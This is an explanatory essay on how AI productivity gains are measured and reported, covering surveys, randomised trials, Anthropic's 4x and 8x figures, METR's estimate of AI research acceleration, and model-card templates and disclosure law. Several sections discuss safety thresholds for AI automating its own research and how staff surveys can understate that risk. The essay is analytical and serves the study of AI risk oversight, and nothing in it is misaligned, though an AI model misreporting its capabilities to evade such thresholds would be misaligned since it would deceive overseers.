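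Without AI, however, she would have spent those 4 hours on something else, not 120 hours on a website. If the website is worth as much to her as 8 hours of ordinary work, her week is worth 44 hours instead of 40, and the value gain is 1.1 times. Both figures are valid, but only the value gain is close to what an employer wants to know. The value gain can also be the larger of the two if AI makes valuable work possible that nobody could have done before.

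People can still misjudge their gains when a survey asks about value. Respondents estimated a median value gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, but in METR's first trial, which covered the same month, developers were slower with AI while believing they were faster. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the trial doesn't prove the survey wrong. METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more value questions. It was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

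METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so people with strong views on AI may also be overrepresented. Surveys of AI companies' staff have the same weaknesses, and METR suggests that the companies prioritize asking managers or productivity researchers over asking individual employees about their own work.

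### Estimates from work records

Work records show what people produced, without relying on their memory. Epoch AI studied the public repository where 41 core contributors have been building Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each merged pull request (an accepted code change) without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate for each one and added up the hours by contributor and day.

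In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these days contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours unassisted, up from 2.0% a year earlier. The growth rate depends heavily on the starting quarter. The 2.0% represents two days out of 101. In the next quarter, the share was 0.7%, or three days out of 422, and measured from then it rose almost twelvefold instead of fourfold.

Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The academic's week wasn't worth 156 hours for the same reason. The estimates themselves are also uncertain. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in the project.

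Epoch's method comes from Amy Deng of METR. According to METR's *Notes*, she used 5,305 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper bound in a similar way. Transcripts give a judge more information than the finished code because they also contain the user's requests and the model's steps. Deng found that AI estimates were within a factor of two to three of human ones, but Epoch warns that this check doesn't apply to its own version.

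Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, goes further and infers from even simpler data that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He relies on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. The inference assumes that a line of code represents as much work as it did before AI, which is doubtful because developers in one trial wrote 47% more lines with AI but took longer to finish.

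Records from many users allow a better comparison. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. They used the output of engineers who never adopted either tool to estimate what the early adopters would have produced without them. They estimated that adopters merged 24% more pull requests over the next four months (interval 14.5% to 33.7%) than they would have without the tools, and the gain showed no clear sign of fading. As a check, they repeated the calculation as if the tools had arrived three months earlier, and found no effect.

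The 24% measures what the new agents added to existing AI tools, because the engineers could already use Copilot in their code editors. It comes from people who started in the first week and were already merging code regularly, and they may have gained more than reluctant users would. Murphy-Hill and his co-authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they disclose this.

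The paper also contains a larger number that is easier to misuse. In weeks when engineers used an agent on five or more days, they merged 50.1% more pull requests than in weeks when they didn't use one. With three days of use, the difference was 15.0%. But an engineer who spends a week coding will both use the agent more and merge more code than in a week of meetings, so the researchers call this result an association. A vendor that advertised "50% more output for daily users" would be presenting this association as an effect of the agent.

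Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed the work beyond writing code to finishing projects. Using records of about 300 million work events at 718 companies, they compared changes at companies that adopted AI with changes over the same period at companies that hadn't yet. They separated assistants, which suggest code while a person writes, from agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own.

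| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12% more (could be chance) | 30% more |
| Saved changes (commits) | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more (could be chance) | 23% more |
| Finished tasks and projects | slightly more (could be chance) | slightly more (could be chance) |

For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished work. Chen and Stratton traced the loss to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. The researchers also checked whether the finished tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a gain, and found no sign of it. The comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in the same way. It also averages over everyone at a company, including people who rarely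 used the tools, so heavy users may have gained more.

Their 23% for pull requests is close to Microsoft's 24%. The two studies used different methods, so their agreement makes it fairly likely that agents raised the amount of code by about that much in early 2026. The evidence that the extra code added as much value is much weaker. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a similar finding, that developers with AI write much more code without releasing a matching amount of new software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites records of 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. In those records, individual gains persisted until May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster.

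### Who gains more

An average can hide large differences between users, and findings differ on who benefits most. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a randomised trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The number of pull requests rose by 26% on average, but the gain was concentrated among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing, which fits METR's first trial, where experienced developers lost time on code they knew well. However, some of the juniors' gain may reflect smaller or more frequent changes, since the trial counted pull requests.

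At Microsoft in 2026, the pattern looked different. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that mid-level engineers merged 21.3% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use. Junior engineers and senior managers both gained more. Staff who had been at the company for less than 5 years or more than 15 also gained more than those in between. The newest employees may simply have been settling in, and the researchers advise caution about their result.

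The change could come from the tools. An assistant that completes lines of code helps most when the user doesn't know what to write, while the user of an agent must be able to divide up the work and check the result. One senior Microsoft engineer said a coding task often took 5 to 10 clarifying prompts and then several more to report errors, with a wait of 10 to 15 minutes each time. The engineer still found the agent useful because the waits left time for reviews and meetings. A junior engineer with no other work to switch to might see the same waits as wasted time.

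The type of codebase probably matters too, though the numbers are less clear. Becker and colleagues thought that AI might help much more on small new projects than on the large old ones in their trial. In the follow-up, METR recruited its new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. Their time fell by only 4% with AI, compared with 18% for the returning developers. This doesn't support the idea that AI helps more on small projects, but the intervals overlap too much to conclude that it helps less, and the two groups may have held back different tasks.

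Differences between products are just as easy to misread. Microsoft's engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. Microsoft had given Claude Code to particular divisions and individuals, so the two tools had different users doing different work. A fair comparison would need to assign the tools at random, as METR did with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6.

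### Medicine and laboratory work

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* and summarised it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its AI system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

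These large gaps are between the AI and the physicians. Measuring what users gain would require comparing physicians with and without the AI. We can't assume that physicians with the AI would match its 83%, because they can overrule a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* explains that, in earlier research, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A new analysis led by the institute found this conclusion too pessimistic because people learn over time. A short trial could therefore understate what experienced users would gain.

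The Swedish mammography trial measured AI in actual use. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to have their scans read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms.

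The researchers also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which matter more to patients than the detection rate. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so reporting only the accuracy would leave out a large part of the gain. The Swedish figures are more modest than Microsoft's, but they are much better evidence of what a clinic would gain because they come from real patients and from radiologists who used the AI in their normal work.

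A good score for the AI alone may also not carry over to work the user must do by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Most earlier studies tested written planning and information search, and the rare hands-on ones were very small or short.

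Laboratory work depends partly on skills that are hard to put into words, such as noticing that a sample looks wrong, and a model that can write a good protocol may not be able to teach them. With about 75 people in each group, even a fairly large difference could fail to reach statistical significance, so the result doesn't show that the AI had no effect. The result also doesn't cover the models of late 2026, and a developer that wants to report what a newer model adds for novices would have to run the trial again.

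## Defining a productivity multiple

Companies often express uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's or group's output, as a multiple such as "4x more productive". The figure means little until the company defines the output. Staff could write four times as much code without finishing four times as many projects or making four times as much progress. Anthropic, the best-documented case, published multiples for its own staff in April and June 2026 and later let METR examine how fast its models were improving.

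### The 4x in the Mythos Preview system card

The 4x comes from the system card that Anthropic published in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it offered only to selected partners. The company had asked its technical staff how much productivity they gained from the model, compared with having no AI at all. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was "on the order of 4×". (The geometric mean of three answers is the cube root of their product. For answers of 1x, 4x and 16x it is 4x, while the ordinary average is 7x, so a few enthusiastic answers have less influence.)

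Anthropic included the 4x figure in an argument that AI was not yet accelerating its research dramatically, and quoting the figure alone omits that argument. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that can, roughly speaking, compress two years of AI progress into one. The company gave four reasons for believing that Mythos Preview had not reached it, including that a 4x gain on individual tasks produces less than a 2x gain in overall progress.

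The card didn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the question. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June article, added that 130 employees from its research teams had answered in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much output as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. This condition excludes side projects that people take on only because AI makes them quick. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition and METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

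Because the baseline is working with no AI, the figure is also a poor guide to how much Mythos Preview added over earlier models. The system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 reported that 16 employees estimated their gain from that model at a median of 2x and an average of 2.5x. If the two surveys are comparable, upgrading from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview gave a further gain of about 2x at the median, but they may not be, since the first survey was so small.

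In a separate survey in the Mythos Preview card, only one of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Staff can therefore report a large speed-up from a model even when few of them think it could replace a junior colleague.

### Four meanings of one number

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, asked what the 4x meant and distinguished four things that people call productivity uplift. An invented company makes the differences easier to see.

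Suppose the company's staff used to spend half of a 40-hour week coding and half on other work, such as planning, meetings and interpreting results. AI now lets them code eight times as fast but doesn't help with the rest, and they still split their time evenly. Each week, a person produces code that would have taken 160 hours by hand, plus the usual 20 hours of other work.

| Meaning | Question | Answer for this company |
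|---|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would everyone have to work, at everything and without AI, to be equally useful? | 2.8x |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times as many staff, without AI, would be equally useful? | 5.9x |
| Current work acceleration | How many times as long would this week's work have taken without AI? | 4.5x |
| Share of work done by AI | How much of the work did AI do? | 90% of the code |

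The 4.5x is 180 hours divided by 40. It is higher than the 2.8x, which uses a formula explained below, because, as with the academic's website, nobody would have done all of that work by hand. The 5.9x assumes that each doubling of the staff raises output by only half, because larger teams need more coordination and some work can't be divided. The 90% is also an assumption. A reader might take it to mean that staff are ten times as productive, which would be wrong under any of the other three definitions.

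Anthropic's figures diverge in much the same way. In an earlier staff survey, its engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 60% of their work but reported a productivity boost of 50%. They also said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, which is about 16% of all their work.

In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says the work wouldn't have been done without AI, so the company didn't save four years of salary.

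Greenblatt guessed that serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He had low confidence in this guess, but he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. The 4x and 1.55x figures could both be right if the staff were answering a different question. If he came to believe that serial acceleration was 4x, his median forecast for AI that can automate coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years.

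### Converting eight times as much code

In its June article, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (The introduction instead uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline, which would be higher because output began to climb in 2025.) Anthropic called the 8x "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

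The simplest way to correct for this is to treat the job as a fixed mix of tasks. If coding takes up half of the job's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 of its original time, so people work 1/0.5625 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double their speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

The calculation doesn't quite fit Anthropic's figure, though. It assumes that engineers code eight times as *fast*, whereas Anthropic measured eight times as *much* code. If the mix of tasks were fixed, coding eight times as fast would produce only 1.8 times as much code, because engineers would also have to do 1.8 times as much of everything else. Unless AI also sped up the other work, Anthropic's engineers must now be writing far more code for each plan or experiment.

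Kwa, the METR researcher who inferred that researchers' output had more than doubled, used a model that allows for this. In its simplest version, output is the geometric mean of code and other work:

output = √(code × other work)

With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output is √8 ≈ 2.8 times as high. In this model, extra code always increases output, but each additional line adds less than the one before.

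Kwa found that the overall gain hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than this formula assumes. If code is worth little without matching work of other kinds, researchers in Kwa's model would spend less of their time coding (17%). They would have to code about 23 times as fast as before to produce eight times as much code, and would gain 2.7x overall. If code can largely stand in for other work, they would spend 83% of their time coding, about five times as fast as before, and gain 2.9x. Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

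The other assumptions are more doubtful. Kwa assumes that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, and that researchers divide their time to best advance their research. But they may code too much if AI has made coding more enjoyable. He also assumes that AI helps only with code, which makes his estimate too low if it helps with anything else.

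AI tends to write longer code, which weakens the assumption about lines. For ten developers in METR's first trial, Kwa estimates that changes made with AI had 1.83 times as many lines, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. The trial's published figure of 47% more lines adjusts for the expected length of each task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same work, eight times as many lines amount to 4.4 times as much code, and the overall gain falls to √4.4 ≈ 2.1 times. At the upper end of the interval, it falls to 1.8 times. But Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output has more than tripled since.

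Nate Rush, his colleague at METR, finds it plausible that a single researcher's output has doubled, but he objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the remainder has very little value, real code has increased by closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's formula then gives √2.5 ≈ 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. Anthropic's article gives Rush some support, because it lists exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up among the work its staff now do.

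| Interpretation of the 8x | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| Every line counts as the same amount of output | 8x |
| Eight times as much code, in Kwa's model | 2.8x |
| The same, but AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 2.1x |
| Coding is eight times as fast, with a fixed mix of tasks | 1.8x |
| Rush's figure of 2.5 times as much real code, in Kwa's model | 1.6x |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x. Rush's discounts are guesses, so they don't prove that the gain is as low as 1.6x, but they show that moderate discounts are enough to bring it below 2x. Anthropic has the data to check the discounts. For example, it could sample merged changes and count how many are still in use after a few months.

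The June article also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, a figure that is easy to mistake for a productivity multiple. If total output is eight times the old level, the remaining code is up to 1.6 times what an engineer used to merge, even though Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing rather than typing. Anthropic says the remainder includes automatically generated code and gaps in its records, so the share doesn't measure how much code people still write by hand.

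The other number, 52x, comes from a standard test in which Mythos Preview made a small AI training program run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. The 52x figure measures how much faster the program runs, not how much faster a researcher works. Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and considers it informative only for comparing models with each other or with a skilled person on the same test.

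### From faster staff to faster research

Even if Anthropic's staff really worked four times as fast, their research wouldn't necessarily advance four times as fast. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and the company's supply of computing power doesn't grow just because they have more ideas to test. Greenblatt estimates the effect with this formula:

speed of AI research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

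The exponents add up to 1, so research goes four times as fast if both inputs grow fourfold. If only the staff become four times as fast, research goes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt thinks about two-thirds of AI progress comes from this research and the rest from larger training runs. A 4x speed-up of the staff would therefore make AI progress 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.77 times as fast, which he rounds to 1.75. His own guess of a 1.55x speed-up for the staff would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast.

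He regards exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for staff speed as somewhat plausible too, and they make a big difference:

| Exponent for staff speed | AI progress with staff 4x as fast | Staff speed needed for 2x progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.8x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 3.7x |

A true 4x uplift could thus put overall progress on either side of Anthropic's 2x threshold, depending on a number that nobody has measured precisely. Anthropic claimed in the April card that its staff's uplift would have to be roughly ten times larger, or about 40x, to double overall progress. In Greenblatt's formula, that requires an exponent of about 0.25, below the lowest value he considers. Anthropic based the claim on its "best estimates" of how progress depends on researchers' output but didn't publish them. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic may instead have meant that survey answers would have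 to reach 40x, because the answers mostly reflect a general impression, in which case the 4x didn't measure staff speed.

Anthropic also gave some direct evidence that individual productivity gains lead to smaller gains in research progress. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller than staff had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

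### METR's criticism of a staff survey

Staff surveys can also make a model look less capable than it is. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The company relied mainly on their answers to conclude that the model couldn't automate research. METR criticised this in May in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

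The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the model had a 45% chance of replacing a researcher would have given the same answer as someone who thought it had none, even though a 45% chance would not be reassuring. Anthropic also told employees in the questionnaire that it would use their answers to help rule a risk level in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

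Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers but didn't follow up with the others. METR had no reason to believe Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but people may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in conversation than in a form. Anthropic then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one.

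METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage. It also suggested tracking measures that don't depend on opinion, such as how efficiently the company's training methods use computing power.

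These criticisms don't apply directly to the 4x, which comes from a different survey with a different question. Anthropic acknowledged that the likely error in that survey is in the opposite direction. Its staff could therefore have overstated how much the model helped with their own work and understated its ability to replace them.

### METR's estimate of the pace of progress

Anthropic avoids some of these problems by also measuring progress from its models' test results. The April card introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's version of an index by Epoch AI. The AECI combines hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks into a single score for each model. A statistical model jointly estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so scores are comparable even if the models haven't all taken the same tests.

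Anthropic then fits one straight line to its best models' scores from an earlier period and another to those from a later period, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, the ratio is 1.9. In April, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began. Anthropic attributed the increase to advances by human researchers, who had confirmed in interviews that AI had given them little help.

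Later system cards gave mixed assessments. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic judged that the model's ability to automate AI research was well below that of its engineers and "on the expected trendline". According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, the card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and the card for a Haiku model estimated about 1.7x. These figures are multiples of the pace of AI progress, so the fact that they are lower than the earlier 4x doesn't show that the benefit of AI had shrunk.

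METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing around 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free tokens.

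METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

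When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The choice of Anthropic models also matters. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public ones could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate hadn't changed. The scores of unreleased models make that much harder to argue.

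METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's explanation in April.

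Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The AECI result is therefore the main evidence readers can weigh for themselves, and it depends on benchmarks that are mostly internal to Anthropic.

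News coverage soon simplified the finding. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, opens by stating that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, and mentions the restriction to "well specified tasks" only further down.

Anthropic's public wording was less informative than its private estimate. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public report in August described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. "Roughly 2" would have been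 much more informative, because "not yet 2" could also describe a speed-up of 1.2.

The difference mattered because 2x is the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold.

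We can't tell from METR's estimate whether the staff surveyed were right about 4x in March. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. In Greenblatt's formula, this corresponds to staff who work about 4.2 times as fast, which is close to the survey's figure. But the same calculation gives anything from 1.7x to 9x across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, even with the exponent fixed at 0.55. METR's estimate also describes October 2026, when Anthropic had stronger models than in March, and its comparison period already included some help from AI. The estimate is still good evidence that Greenblatt's formula and his guess of 1.55x can't both describe Anthropic in October, unless progress was near the bottom of METR's range.

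## Writing the release document

A developer releasing a model may have test results, maintainers' reviews, a user trial and a staff survey. It must decide which of these to publish, and whether to put the details in the headline or deep in the system card. Researchers have designed templates for this, and governments require some disclosures, but nearly all of these templates and rules concern test methods or risk. The main exception is advertising law, which applies directly to claims like "Model B solves 80% of coding tasks, up from 60%."

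### Four reporting templates

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It is a short document that describes a model's intended uses and users, its performance and its limitations. Its main innovation was reporting performance separately for different groups. One sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gives error rates by age and gender.

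Large developers widely adopted the idea, which grew into the system card. However, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues point out in *EvalCards* (2025) that the original template is older than today's general-purpose models. It includes no instruction to link each claimed ability to the benchmark, prompts and metric used to test it.

Three newer templates are meant to fix this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Dhar and colleagues designed their EvalCards as short summaries for developers to fill in themselves. Developers have rarely filled in long forms, so *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces an online tool that assembles a record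 for each benchmark result from existing databases.

| Template | Tests it covers | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Model card (2019) | Any machine-learning model | Intended uses and users, results by group, data, ethical considerations, caveats |
| STREAM (August 2025) | Chemical and biological benchmarks | A sample question, grading method, exact model version, active safeguards, number of runs, uncertainty, a human baseline |
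| EvalCards (November 2025) | Capability and safety benchmarks | Types of input and output, languages, the benchmark, metric and prompting for each ability, outside risk assessments |
| Evaluation Cards (June 2026) | Benchmark results in public databases | Settings needed to rerun the test, what the benchmark measures, who reported the score, differences between reports |

STREAM is the strictest about conclusions. It requires a developer to state which results would have disproved its conclusion and whether it wrote this down before the test. The developer must also report how long its staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed. These requirements would suit a productivity claim equally well.

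None of the four templates requires a developer to report what people get done with the model. A model card names the intended users but doesn't have to report what they achieved. STREAM's 28 criteria don't apply to trials with people, though an appendix gives preliminary guidance on such trials. EvalCards and Evaluation Cards are built around a model's score on a benchmark, so neither has an obvious place to report a user trial.

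*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose, including how many people use a model, for what and where. But heavy use is weak evidence of a gain. The software developers in METR's first trial used AI on most of the tasks where they were allowed to and believed it helped, but they took longer with it than without it.

### What developers leave out

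*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares STREAM with three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of the time. All three came out before STREAM, so the comparison shows how far developers had to go to meet the standard but can't show whether they have since complied.

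At least one of the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full. The counts for individual tests were lower. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. No report included a sample question, full details of how the testers had got the best performance out of the model, or specific results that would have overturned its conclusions.

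An omission in OpenAI's report hid a capability gain between o1 and its successor, o3. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model finds faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio, which makes the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the easier format in its report but hadn't explained how much the format mattered, so only readers who already knew could have guessed that the tie might be misleading.

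Reuel and colleagues checked reporting on a much larger scale, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. Records for agent benchmarks never included the plan or limits of the test. Where both the developer and an outsider reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders recorded 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers recorded none.

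That comparison is probably too harsh on developers. The tool collects its data from databases and leaderboards, which may omit a setting that a company stated in a footnote. But a setting stated only in a footnote is also hard for a buyer to find. Outsiders rarely have a second report to consult, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 52% of the 181 groups of results that several organisations had reported, the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold, though some of those differences could be due to chance.

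Two narrower audits reached similar conclusions. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) covered 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found contamination tests in only three. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined whether 40 reports on open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) tested the features they presented as new. Of 28 reports, 11 had a controlled test of at least one such claim, and 4 tested them all. Without a controlled test, readers can't tell whether a new training method, more data or something else produced the gain.

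Even complete reports would be hard to compare, because companies choose different benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most common, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

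Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks more to tell a story of progress than to allow comparison.

That conclusion fits the inconsistent labels better than it fits the variety of benchmarks. Developers have good reasons to add new tests when models have nearly solved the old ones, or when a model is meant for a particular job. Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, so some missing scores may be in the system cards. A developer could solve much of the problem by keeping a fixed set of benchmarks from one release to the next and explaining why it drops any of them.

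### Duties about risk and duties about benefits

Most legal duties to report on AI models concern risk. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. For models that pose a systemic risk, Article 55 also requires evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets standards for these evaluations. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says the evaluations must demonstrate internal validity (the test supports the conclusion), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (other people can repeat it). A productivity claim needs the same three properties, but the requirement is in the code's safety and security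 chapter, which is about systemic risk.

Article 53 is the closest the AI Act comes to a duty about benefits. It requires developers to give companies that build products on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Those companies could use the information to check a sales claim, but the developer doesn't have to publish it or measure what users gain.

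California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new one. The report must include the model's intended uses, and the largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about that risk but has no equivalent rule for claims about productivity. New York's RAISE Act is also about safety. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a single reporting standard that would satisfy both state laws and the EU code, but it too covers only risk.

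Advertising law covers claims about benefits. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. If they cite a test, it must support the claim. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool's developers had trained it only on academic writing, and independent tests found 53% accuracy on general text. Workado's claim was unconditional because it omitted the kind of text on which the tool worked.

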